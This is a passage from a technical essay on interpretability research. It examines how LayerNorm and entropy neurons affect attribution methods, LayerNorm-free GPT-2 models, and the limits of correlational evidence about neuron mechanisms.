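DLA overstates what the model would lose without a head that promotes the correct token, because the other components' contributions would grow if the head were removed. But it understates the effect of an entropy neuron, because removing the neuron changes the output almost entirely through this growth.

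The error may have only mild consequences for finding circuits (sets of components that together perform a task). Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large error rarely changes which ones a researcher includes. A wrong choice is most likely for borderline components, if the error differs much between them.

### Attribution patching and the LayerNorm prediction

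Other methods estimate effects by using gradients to approximate activation patching, an experiment on two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, the clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt might have Mary giving the bag. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and records the change in some output $M$, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

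This takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching replaces these runs with the linear estimate

$$\Delta M \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M \cdot (\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* puts the speedup at about 30,000 times for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions.

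Nanda also predicted when LayerNorm would make the estimate inaccurate. As the Jacobian showed, the normalized vector has zero derivative along the original vector, so the estimate leaves out any change in that direction. This should matter little for small patches, because a single head's output is usually almost orthogonal to the rest of the residual stream. But a patch that replaces the whole stream also removes the old one, and the estimated effect of that removal is zero.

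In the three-token model, let the corrupted stream be $4\mathbf{e}_1$ and the clean one $4\mathbf{e}_2$, and let $M$ be A's logit minus B's. Patching takes $M$ from 4 to −4, a change of −8. The gradient estimate is −4, because it includes the effect of adding $4\mathbf{e}_2$ but not of removing $4\mathbf{e}_1$. With the scale frozen, the estimate is −8, which is exact because both streams have the same length.

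Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate, which is evidence against LayerNorm being the main cause of the method's errors in real models. Baroni and colleagues compared a version of the model without LayerNorm with the ordinary fine-tuned one on 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the method was known to perform badly. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all positions and calculated how much lower the total was without LayerNorm. The average reduction over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the errors grew slightly, but by little compared with the variation between layers.

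Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, must be the main limit. This is reasonable, but the test covers only one task in one small model. Removing LayerNorm also required the remaining weights to adapt, which may have made the other nonlinearities harder to approximate and so hidden an improvement. And when two prompts differ by a single name, their residual streams probably have much in common at many positions, so cases as bad as the one in the three-token model would be rare.

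*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error in attribution patching into a quadratic term and a smaller remainder. The quadratic term depends on the curvature of the rest of the network, which the paper found to be 2 to 66 times that of the patched component and almost uncorrelated with it. The paper assumes that LayerNorm is nearly linear under normal operating conditions, but does not test this separately.

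Their correction, which adds an estimate of the quadratic term, should nevertheless suit entropy neurons. If a neuron's write is small and orthogonal to the rest of the stream, and has no direct path, the gradient predicts twice the true effect of zero-ablating the neuron. The quadratic term is minus half of that prediction, so adding it corrects the estimate. This ratio of one half would also stand out in the score that Zhang and Wang use to flag unreliable estimates. These predictions follow from the algebra of the final normalization and still need to be checked on real neurons.

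### Gradients that add up to zero

Some methods divide credit among components by multiplying each component's output by the gradient of a logit. If the scale is allowed to change when the gradient is computed, the credits add up to zero, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, however large the logit is. This happens because multiplying the whole residual stream by a constant doesn't change the normalized vector, so the gradient of any logit is orthogonal to the stream.

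For $\mathbf{x} = 4\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2$ in the three-token model, the gradient of A's logit is

$$\nabla z_A = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(0.4\,\mathbf{e}_1 - 0.8\,\mathbf{e}_2\right)$$

The component that writes $4\mathbf{e}_1$ gets a credit of 0.72, and the one that writes $2\mathbf{e}_2$ gets −0.72. Freezing the scale makes the gradient $2\mathbf{e}_1/\sigma$ and the credits 3.58 and 0, which add up to A's logit.

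Several attribution methods therefore treat the scale as a constant in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces this rule to work by Ali and colleagues from 2022. *RelP* (2025) uses it in a variant of attribution patching to prevent what it calls "relevance collapse", the loss of credit in normalization layers. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* instead freezes the scale to estimate what happens when several components change together. It also adds a correction for products in which both factors depend on the same input, and reports that the two changes together help considerably more than either alone.

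At the final normalization, all these methods miss the same effects that DLA misses. If a neuron adds $6\mathbf{e}_3$ to the stream above, a frozen-scale gradient attributes no effect to it for any token. The ordinary gradient, taken while the neuron is active, predicts that removing the neuron would widen A's lead over B by 0.69, close to the true figure of 0.72. The match is partly luck, because the prediction is twice the true value for small writes, but the ordinary gradient does at least detect the neuron's effect.

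The orthogonality of the exact gradient also complicates experiments that delete a direction from the residual stream. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how Qwen3.6-27B represents a passage's language when a question depends on it. The prompt contained a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, and the model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. When Mazaheri replaced the middle-layer residual stream at the question with the one from a passage in another language, the model often gave that other language's symbol. This result left open whether the switch depended on a single direction.

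The language name's logit can be read out from that layer through an averaged linear map $J$ and the final RMSNorm. The gradient of this logit, the obvious direction to project out, is orthogonal to the activation, so projecting it out would have removed nothing. The experiment would then have shown no effect even if the model relied entirely on the language's representation.

Mazaheri used $J^\top W_U[z]$ instead, where $W_U[z]$ is the unembedding row for the language name $z$. This vector leaves out the normalization, so it does not depend on the activation and can have a nonzero dot product with it. In the three-token model, the equivalent vector for token A is $2\mathbf{e}_1$. Projecting it out removes $4\mathbf{e}_1$ and reduces A's logit to zero.

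At layer 39, removing this direction lowered the rate of switched answers by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how Mazaheri paired the passages. At least half of the switched answers remained, so something else in the stream also contributes. Removing an equally long piece of the activation along a random direction changed the rate by at most about 1 point. Removing the directions for other languages also had little effect, so the result seems specific to the language in question. The fixed vector is necessary for this experiment because the exact gradient cannot be used.

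### When a frozen scale is safe

Nanda thought that treating the scale as constant was principled if the model does not use LayerNorm as a meaningful nonlinearity, and "pretty broken" if it does. Entropy neurons are a case where models do use it this way. The tiny transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke trained to combine evidence also do, and in them the scale accounts for most of the gain from a second piece of evidence.

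Freezing the final scale often does not change which token ranks first, because rescaling alone cannot reorder the tokens in a model without an output bias. GPT-2 Small has such a bias, so freezing the scale can put tokens with similar logits in the wrong order.

One can check how much a constant scale distorts the size of each effect without running the model again, because the new scale follows from the length of the component's output and its dot product with the residual stream. Multiplying the relative change $\sigma/\sigma' - 1$ by the gap between two tokens' frozen-scale logits gives the error in that gap, again leaving out the bias. If the gap is 9 and the scale falls by 0.2%, the error is about 0.02. That hardly matters for a head that contributes a whole logit, but it is as large as the effect of a neuron that contributes only 0.02.

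A small direct contribution doesn't justify ignoring the scale when measuring entropy, calibration or the loss, because the component may affect them mainly through the scale. Removing many components together also needs its own check, because the error from freezing the scale can be small for each component but large for the group. For example, if a hundred neurons have outputs orthogonal to each other and to the rest of the stream, and removing any one of them lowers the scale by 0.1%, removing all of them lowers it by about 11%.

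## What happens to these neurons when LayerNorm is removed

In an ordinary model, treating the scale as a constant is an approximation. Baroni and colleagues retrained all four sizes of GPT-2 so that every normalization divides by a fixed number, which makes the approximation exact. Final-layer neurons in these models have no scale path, so the models are well suited to studying what entropy neurons do without one.

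The conclusion in the first preprint, from July 2025, was that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the later version for the ICLR 2026 conference, claims only that GPT-2 models can perform comparably without it once training is over. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the four models all belong to one family and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters. The figures below come from the preprint.

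### Replacing one normalization at a time

The replacement keeps everything in LayerNorm except the division by a scale that depends on the input:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - m(\mathbf{x})}{\bar\sigma} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average scale over the tokens of a training batch, and it stays fixed after the replacement. The remaining operation is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so one can fold it into the next layer's weights.

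Replacing all the normalizations at once damages the model irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time, training for a few steps after each replacement while the loss recovered. They started with the normalizations that feed the MLPs, from the first layer to the last. They then replaced those that feed the attention heads, first for the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and then for the values, which determine what it copies. They replaced the final normalization last. In GPT-2 Small, they made all 37 replacements between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens in each step.

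Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, found that the order in which GPT-2 Small's normalizations were removed affected the loss. Removing the final normalization last raised the loss only slightly. Removing it first made the loss jump, and after 400 more steps it was still 3.138, whereas it usually recovered to between 3.0 and 3.1.

An earlier form of the procedure broke down on the two largest models. Baroni and colleagues fixed this partly by updating the average scale during training and partly by adding a second term to the training loss:

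$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\right]$$

The average runs over all positions, $\sigma$ is the scale at the final normalization, and $\hat\sigma$ is the current mean scale over all positions except the first token and end-of-text tokens, which have unusually large scales in GPT-2. The term pushes every position towards the same scale, so that a fixed number becomes a good substitute for the actual scale.

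Entropy neurons make the scale vary, so this term discouraged their mechanism even before the final normalization was gone.

The residual stream became more even after LayerNorm was removed. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600 in the middle layers, but without LayerNorm it stayed between roughly 300 and 500, even in runs that didn't use the extra loss term. The attention sinks partly remained. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%.

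### What removal costs

Fine-tuning itself changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues also trained a control for each size, with the same number of steps and learning rates but with LayerNorm intact and no extra loss term. They trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and also tested on the Pile, after removing texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original, OpenWebText | Control, OpenWebText | LayerNorm-free, OpenWebText | Cost over control, OpenWebText | Cost over control, filtered Pile | Cost over original, filtered Pile |
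|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Without the controls, removing LayerNorm could look either beneficial or more harmful than it is. On OpenWebText, all four LayerNorm-free models have a lower loss than the originals, but only because they had extra training on that kind of text, and the controls improved more. On the filtered Pile, the same training raised the models' loss. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.073 of GPT-2 Large's 0.081 increase there.

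Removing LayerNorm raises loss by less than 0.07 relative to the controls in every model, and by less than 0.03 in the two largest. Training for longer did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit. The training needed for removal grows more slowly than model size. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but took about 2.6 times as many tokens.

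On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median token loss hardly differs (1.09 and 1.01). Three texts out of 10,000 cause the entire increase. They contain tabs, form feeds and similar characters that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss on single tokens exceeds a million after some of these characters.

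Such losses are impossible with LayerNorm because the normalized vector has a fixed length (about 40 in GPT-2 XL before the gain), which limits how far apart two logits can be. A constant scale removes this limit, so if an unfamiliar token makes the residual stream a thousand times longer, the stream's contribution to every logit also becomes a thousand times larger.

### Ablating the neurons

A commenter on Heimersheim's post predicted that entropy neurons would disappear from a sufficiently trained model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues looked for them by dividing the length of each final-layer neuron's output weights by its LogitVar. The same neurons ranked highest in the original, control and LayerNorm-free models. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three are neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144.

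They mean-ablated these three neurons on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. The control showed the same pattern, but weaker. In the LayerNorm-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

The contrast between 3% and 0.1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuron that acted through the direct path could show a similar contrast. In a well-calibrated model, the effects of small changes on the loss largely cancel when averaged, but their effects on entropy may not.

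The null result in the LayerNorm-free model follows largely from the algebra. When the scale is fixed, a neuron can affect the output only through the direct path, and for a neuron that writes to the effective null space, that effect is close to zero by definition. Freezing the scale in the original model tests nearly the same thing without retraining.

Fine-tuning could have changed this result by giving the neurons a direct path to the output. But GPT-2 Medium trained on about 160 million more tokens after its final LayerNorm was removed, and the neurons developed no visible new function in that time.

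Stolfo and colleagues attributed about 80% of the effect of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small to LayerNorm, so roughly a fifth of the average effect should remain when the scale is fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that almost none remained in either GPT-2 Small or Medium. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the direct path, or changes of opposite sign may have cancelled in the average. Reporting the average absolute change at each position would distinguish between these explanations.

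### The weights outlast the function

After LayerNorm was removed, the neurons kept their large output weights and low LogitVar, even though these no longer had any effect. Baroni and colleagues computed the singular values of each unembedding matrix. The effective null space shrank slightly after fine-tuning in Small and Medium, but it was almost the same size in the control and LayerNorm-free versions. In all three versions, the top neuron still wrote mostly into the null space.

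The pattern probably survived partly because nothing removed the weights. Weight decay should eventually shrink unused output weights, but these runs were far too short. With the standard form of weight decay and the settings for GPT-2 Medium, 500 steps would shrink an otherwise unused weight by at most 0.3%. The extra loss term somewhat favored shrinking these neurons, but evidently not enough to change which ones ranked highest. The pattern's survival therefore shows only one thing about training, that a few hundred steps do not erase it.

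The neurons' smaller effect in the control is harder to explain, and Baroni and colleagues say in their post about the work that they have no good explanation yet. They suspect their fine-tuning settings and suggest that the smaller null space may contribute. A smaller null space would strengthen the direct path, but it would not by itself weaken the scale path, which depends on the length of the vector the neuron writes and how it lines up with the residual stream. The total effect could shrink if the two paths now oppose each other, if the neuron's activation varies less, or if the rest of the stream has grown. Comparing how much each neuron makes the scale vary before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities.

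### Overconfidence

Baroni and colleagues studied these neurons because the LayerNorm-free models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53 without LayerNorm. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The preprint gives the original model's error as 0.0019 but its 95% interval as 0.018 to 0.020, so the figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error rose by about 80%.

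The disabled neurons may explain part of the fall in entropy, since ablating them also lowers it. But 3% of 2.86 is about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the fall. The fall also includes any effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because it is measured against the original model.

GPT-2 Small allows a closer comparison, because ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the LayerNorm-free model. Its loss still differed from that model's by about 0.06, which is nearly the whole gap between the two models in the table above. Losing these neurons therefore seems to explain almost none of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes. But the remaining gap need not be due to confidence at all, because the LayerNorm-free model may also be worse at ranking tokens. One could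 check by dividing its logits by a single well-chosen temperature and seeing how much of the gap closes.

The match in entropy may be a coincidence, because fixing the scale and ablating a neuron are different interventions. The fixed scale is an average taken while the neuron is active, so it keeps the neuron's average effect on confidence and loses only the variation between positions. Mean ablation, by contrast, also lowers the average scale.

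In the three-token model, suppose the stream is always $4\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2$ and the neuron adds $6\mathbf{e}_3$ at half of the positions. The scale alternates between 2.24 and 3.74, and the average entropy is 0.66. Mean ablation adds $3\mathbf{e}_3$ everywhere, which gives a scale of 2.69 and lowers the entropy to 0.63. Fixing the scale at its average, 2.99, raises the entropy to 0.69. Replacing the final normalization therefore disables the neuron without necessarily making the model more confident. If the model does become more confident, the cause may be how the other weights adapted.

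One possible cause is that the residual stream grew. In *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) phase out normalization with one gate for the whole network and identify the final normalization as an anchor for the scale. Without it, a model can reduce its loss on tokens it already predicts well by increasing the stream's norm. The extra loss term that Baroni and colleagues used would not prevent this, because it pushes the scales towards their current mean, which can drift. On text like the training data, the high loss from confident mistakes should limit the growth, but the model might still be overconfident on other text. This explanation is inferred from the formulas and could be tested by comparing the average scale at the end of training with the fixed $\bar\sigma$.

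The preprint reports the control's results for GPT-2 XL on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile, and they make the findings harder to interpret. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| Measure | Original | Control | LayerNorm-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

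The LayerNorm-free model has lower entropy than the original but higher entropy than the control. Loss and entropy would be equal on average if tokens occurred at the predicted rates, so the difference between them roughly measures overconfidence. By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for almost all of the increase in overconfidence, but calibration error increases only when LayerNorm is removed. By either measure, removing LayerNorm adds much less overconfidence in XL than the comparison with the original suggests for Medium. At ICLR, Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

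### The exception in GPT-2 XL

The neurons also behave differently in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. According to the authors' post, the top three neurons in GPT-2 Small make the model less confident, while those in XL make it more confident, though their effect is about a tenth as strong. An appendix to the preprint describes XL as the exception because ablating the neurons makes it more confident. That wording is probably reversed, since ablation makes Medium more confident too.

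Selecting neurons by the ratio of weight length to LogitVar does not determine whether they raise or lower confidence, because the ratio does not depend on whether a neuron extends or cancels what is already in the residual stream. Smaller models also contain neurons that can raise confidence. The top neuron in GPT-2 Small by this ratio is 11.584, and when Stolfo and colleagues clipped it on repeated text, entropy rose slightly.

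The direct path is the other possible explanation. The singular values of the unembedding decline more gradually in the larger GPT-2 models, so a neuron that writes along the weakest directions is more likely to change the logits directly. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this less distinct null space may be why the effect is so weak in XL. When the scale path is that weak, even a small direct effect could determine the sign. The output bias is a less likely explanation, because it hardly affects XL's predictions. Repeating the ablation with the scale frozen would show which path is responsible.

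Size alone does not explain the reversal. Kuleshova and colleagues studied models several times larger than GPT-2 XL, and ablating the neurons they selected lowered the entropy, as it does in GPT-2 Small and Medium.

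## What correlations can and cannot show about mechanism

The best evidence about entropy neurons comes from interventions, but researchers usually find these neurons through correlations and often use correlations to argue that they are important. Some correlations are across neurons (rho against the LayerNorm share, or weight norm against importance). Others are across tokens (residual norm against entropy) or models (dropout against the size of the null space).

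### Rho and the LayerNorm share

In GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, the neurons that write most into the effective null space (those with the highest rho) also have the highest LayerNorm shares, and Stolfo and colleagues count this as evidence for their mechanism. Part of this relation follows from how the two measures are defined. The LayerNorm share is 1 minus a ratio whose numerator is the neuron's effect with the LayerNorm scale frozen. A neuron with a high rho has little direct effect on the logits, so this numerator tends to be small and the share tends to be high.

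A simple model shows how much correlation this alone can produce. Suppose the null directions have singular values of zero and all other directions have equal ones. With the scale frozen, a write of fixed length then moves the logits in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If both paths push the loss the same way and the scale path's effect $S$ does not depend on rho, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{S}{S + D\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

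where $D$ is the direct effect at a rho of zero. With $S = D$, the share rises from 0.50 at GPT-2 Small's chance level of rho (0.125) to 0.70 at a rho of 0.9 and 0.88 at 0.99. No fact about a trained model went into these numbers. The relation is still only a tendency, because opposing paths can break it, as in the earlier example with a rho of 0.99 and a negative share.

The formula also shows that a high share does not imply importance, because the share is 1 whenever rho is exactly 1, however small $S$ is.

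One could measure the built-in part of the correlation with placebo neurons, which keep the real neurons' activations but replace each neuron's output weights with a random vector of the same length and the same rho. One would then recompute the share for each placebo. Any correlation among the placebos would come from the algebra. If the real neurons had higher shares than their placebos, training must have done something more, such as aligning the neurons' writes with content already in the residual stream.

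The scatter plots do contain information that the algebra doesn't supply. A layer need not have any neuron with a rho near 1, and random output weights would almost never produce one. The bottom singular directions could also have mattered for the loss despite their small singular values, as Xu found in other models. In that case, a high rho would not have gone with a small frozen-scale effect. The effects are also large enough to matter. In the LLaMA2 plot, Stolfo and colleagues colour each neuron by how much its ablation changes the entropy, and some neurons with a high rho and a high share show clear changes.

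But the plots cannot show why such neurons formed, because they would look the same whether training produced the neurons because they regulate confidence or as a by-product of something else.

### Residual norm and entropy

If a larger scale makes predictions less confident, tokens whose residual stream has a larger norm might have higher output entropy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in *The Tell-Tale Norm*. They were looking for a sign of reasoning inside the model, not for entropy neurons. The table gives their Spearman correlations (rank correlations, from −1 to 1) between final output entropy and four quantities measured in the last quarter of the layers.

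| Quantity | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Entropy of the attention weights | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Entropy of the layer's own prediction | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Entropy of the hidden state | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.32 |

The norm has the strongest correlation in every model, and the sign is the one that the scale path predicts.

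The negative values in the third row are odd, because a late layer's own prediction should resemble the final one. They probably arise because the published formula multiplies the hidden state by the output matrix without normalizing it first. A longer hidden state then gives larger logits and lower entropy, so the third row may only repeat the result in the first. The fourth row has the same problem, because its measure applies a softmax directly to the hidden state. Both rows are therefore weak alternatives to the norm as an explanation.

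The scale path is one of several possible explanations for the correlation. Another is that the type of word may affect both the norm and the entropy. In layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with large norms include "if", "then", "so" and "but". A sentence can continue in many ways after "but", so the entropy there would be high regardless of the norm. Comparing occurrences of the same word in different contexts would control for this.

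Uncertainty about the next token could also affect the norm, so the correlation could reflect influence in both directions. Earlier layers may already represent this uncertainty, which could cause later components to write longer vectors. An entropy neuron that responds to uncertainty would be one example. The output entropy itself can't affect the norm at the same position, because the model computes the entropy afterwards.

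Layer position matters more for another of the paper's results. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, computed across all layers, between the norm and the activation of "reasoning" features from sparse autoencoders. Both quantities rise steeply near the end of the network, so depth alone could account for much of the correlation. Depth is a less natural explanation for the norm's correlation with the final entropy, because the entropy has only one value per token. But most of the norms in that calculation come from earlier layers, and the final normalization divides only by the scale of the last state.

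Zhang and colleagues, borrowing from computer vision, suggest that a critical token needs well-separated logits, which require a longer vector. But well-separated logits mean low entropy, so this explanation predicts the wrong sign for the correlation between norm and entropy. The final RMSNorm also discards the vector's length before the model computes the logits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single explanation seems to cover the relation between the norm and reasoning.

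They also multiplied hidden states with unusually large norms by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers, and compared this with doing the same to random tokens. Suppressing 1% of the tokens in each of these layers lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 85.3% to 52.8% when the tokens had high norms and to 75.4% when they were random. This is good evidence that the model needs what it computes at high-norm positions, but not that the norm sets the entropy. Later layers add their outputs to the shrunken stream at normal size, so those outputs outweigh what earlier layers wrote. The same multiplication applied just before the final normalization would change nothing.

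A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The scale could vary by only 1% between tokens and still have a correlation of 0.6 with entropy. But a 1% change in the scale moves the entropy by only about 0.01 nats when the prediction's logits have a weighted variance of 1. A direct test would divide every final state by the average scale instead of its own and measure how much of the variation in entropy disappears.

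#### When the correlation has the wrong sign

A single neuron's activation can mislead even more. The clipping experiment showed that neuron 11.2378 makes the model less confident, but in the duplicated passages its activation rose while the entropy fell, which on its own would suggest the opposite.

Heating a house produces the same pattern. The heating runs most on cold days, so its use correlates with low temperatures even though it warms the house. Whenever a component responds to the quantity it regulates, the correlation between the two can be positive, negative or zero, whatever the component's effect.

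### Differences between models

The comparison of two Pythia 160M models, one trained with dropout and one without, is stronger than a correlation in one respect, because the experimenters set the dropout and a common cause is therefore not a concern. However, there is only one pair. Training runs that differ only in random seed also produce somewhat different weights, and without such runs to compare, nobody knows how much of the gap in singular values is ordinary variation. The ten or so smallest singular values all differ in the same direction, but they come from the same two matrices, so they aren't ten separate observations.

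Comparing published models from different families gives more data points but doesn't isolate the effect of any one variable, because the models differ in data, size, optimizer and architecture at once. A few models trained with each setting, even small ones, would be more informative than another dozen published models.

### Weight norm and importance

Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons must be important because they keep large output weights despite weight decay. The underlying idea is sound. Under an ordinary squared penalty of strength $\lambda$, a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ stops changing when the benefit of making it 1% longer equals the added penalty, which is $0.01\,\lambda|\mathbf{w}|^2$. At that point, a longer vector must therefore bring a larger benefit per 1% increase in length.

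However, this is the benefit of making the weight slightly longer, not the benefit of having the neuron at all. The argument also depends on the optimizer. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size. The length a weight settles at therefore depends mainly on how consistently its gradient points one way, so a small but steady benefit can keep a weight large.

Two earlier results show that a neuron's weight norm is only loosely connected to its importance. In the models without LayerNorm, the neurons kept their large weights but no longer had any effect, and in Llama-3-8B the candidate neurons have smaller weights than the rest of their layer. A large norm is a good reason to examine a neuron, but the neuron's total effect is a much better measure of its importance.

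### Interventions that narrow the explanation

Ablation avoids the problems of common causes and reversed influence because the researcher sets the activation. It still needs a good control group, ideally neurons matched for how far they move the residual stream, $|n_i - \bar n_i|\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|$, rather than just random neurons.

Even a well-controlled ablation can't separate the two paths, which is why one also has to freeze the scale.

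Changing only the LayerNorm scale, as when measuring the indirect effect, tests whether that change is enough to produce the effect. Freezing the scale can give a different result when the direct path and the path through the scale interact, so agreement between the two tests is stronger evidence than either result alone.

The last test is to rescale the logits after the ablation, using a temperature that makes the model as confident as it was before, and then check how much of the ablation's effect remains. No published study appears to have done this for an entropy neuron, but a paper on a different problem has worked out the design.

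### Restoring the temperature

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, studied small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. They first memorize their training examples and may learn to handle new ones only thousands of steps later, a delay known as grokking. Holding the weight norm, the overall length of the weights, at a higher value throughout training makes the delay longer. Larger weights also produce larger logits, so this result alone does not show that the weight norm sets the delay.

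Truong separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so it changes the logit scale and leaves the norm alone. The design has three conditions, and the figures here are for addition modulo 59:

1. At the baseline norm, the median network generalized after 3,675 steps ($T_0$).
2. With the norm 15% higher, it took 12,600 steps ($T_1$).
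3. With the norm still 15% higher but the temperature raised until the logit scale was back at its baseline value, it took about 5,200 steps ($T_2$).

The recovery fraction is

$$\frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1 - T_0}$$

which is 0.83 here (95% interval 0.82 to 0.85) and 0.89 for addition modulo 97 (0.88 to 0.91). Most of the effect of the norm therefore runs through the logit scale. The time the networks took to memorize the training examples barely changed with the temperature, so the temperature did not just speed up training in general.

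Truong avoids the term "mediation fraction". In mediation analysis, that would refer to an estimate of the natural indirect effect, which is what would happen if the logit scale took exactly the values it has under the other norm and everything else stayed the same. The temperature doesn't achieve this, because it acts throughout training, while Truong matched the logit scale only at the step where the network generalized. The scale may have followed a different course before that. The recovery fraction measures only how much of the outcome returns when one quantity is restored in this particular way.

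The paper also reports that, across twelve combinations of norm and temperature, the logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the delay. Truong gives this correlation less weight than the intervention, because the logit scale at that step is itself an outcome of training. The logit scale also does not fully account for the delay. In the data for 59, there were two pairs of settings in which the networks ended with the same logit scale but different norms, and the network with the larger norm took 13% longer in one pair and 16% longer in the other.

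The numbers apply to small networks on modular arithmetic. A transformer without LayerNorm responded to the norm and temperature in the same directions, but its logit scale was too erratic to compute a recovery fraction from.

#### The same test for a neuron

The three conditions for a neuron in the final layer would be the intact model, the model with the neuron ablated, and the ablated model with its confidence restored. This version is cleaner than the original because no training happens between the intervention and the outcome.

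In the three-token model, the neuron that adds $\mathbf{e}_1 + 6\mathbf{e}_3$ had a share of −0.55 when A was the correct token. Zero-ablating it lowers the entropy from 0.68 to 0.51 nats, and the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions is 0.031. Applying a temperature of 1.33 to the ablated prediction brings the entropy back to 0.68 and reduces the divergence to 0.003. About 90% of the neuron's effect on the prediction is therefore a change in confidence, which could not be inferred from its negative share.

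However, the test cannot identify which path the neuron uses. When only two tokens are likely, directly lowering the leading token's logit can have the same effect as raising the temperature. If their logits differ by 6, subtracting 1.2 from the leader's logit or dividing both logits by 1.25 reduces the gap to 4.8 and gives the same probabilities. One still has to freeze the LayerNorm scale to tell the two paths apart.

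Fitting a separate temperature at every position is likely to produce some recovery for any neuron, so random neurons need the same fit for comparison.

### What ablation leaves uncertain

Ablation can give a neuron an activation that never occurs naturally at that position. For a neuron that is usually silent, mean ablation does this at most positions. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, so that its mean is 0.1. Mean ablation then subtracts 9.9 at the few active positions and adds 0.1 at all the others. The two groups contribute equally to the average size of the change, because deviations above and below a mean always balance. If the effects are roughly proportional to the change in activation, about half of the total measured effect comes from positions where the neuron was inactive.

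The result also depends on the value to which activations are clipped. For natural text with repeated phrases, Stolfo and colleagues used the neuron's average on random text rather than its average in a first copy. The 70% and 20% reductions in entropy reported for neuron 11.2378 therefore come from experiments that differ in both the text and the clipping value.

Neurons can also mask each other's effects. Neurons in the final layer work in parallel, so ablating one does not change the activations of the others, as ablating an attention head can change later heads. But their effects on the LayerNorm scale overlap. In the three-token model, let the stream be $4\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2$ and let two neurons add $6\mathbf{e}_3$ and $-6\mathbf{e}_3$. They cancel, and the entropy is 0.51. Ablating either one raises the entropy to 0.80, so each seems to make the model more confident, but ablating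 both changes nothing. Single ablations cannot reveal this. It could happen in GPT-2, where some pairs of neurons write in nearly opposite directions. Ablating such neurons in pairs as well as singly would test for it and take little compute.

### Effect and function

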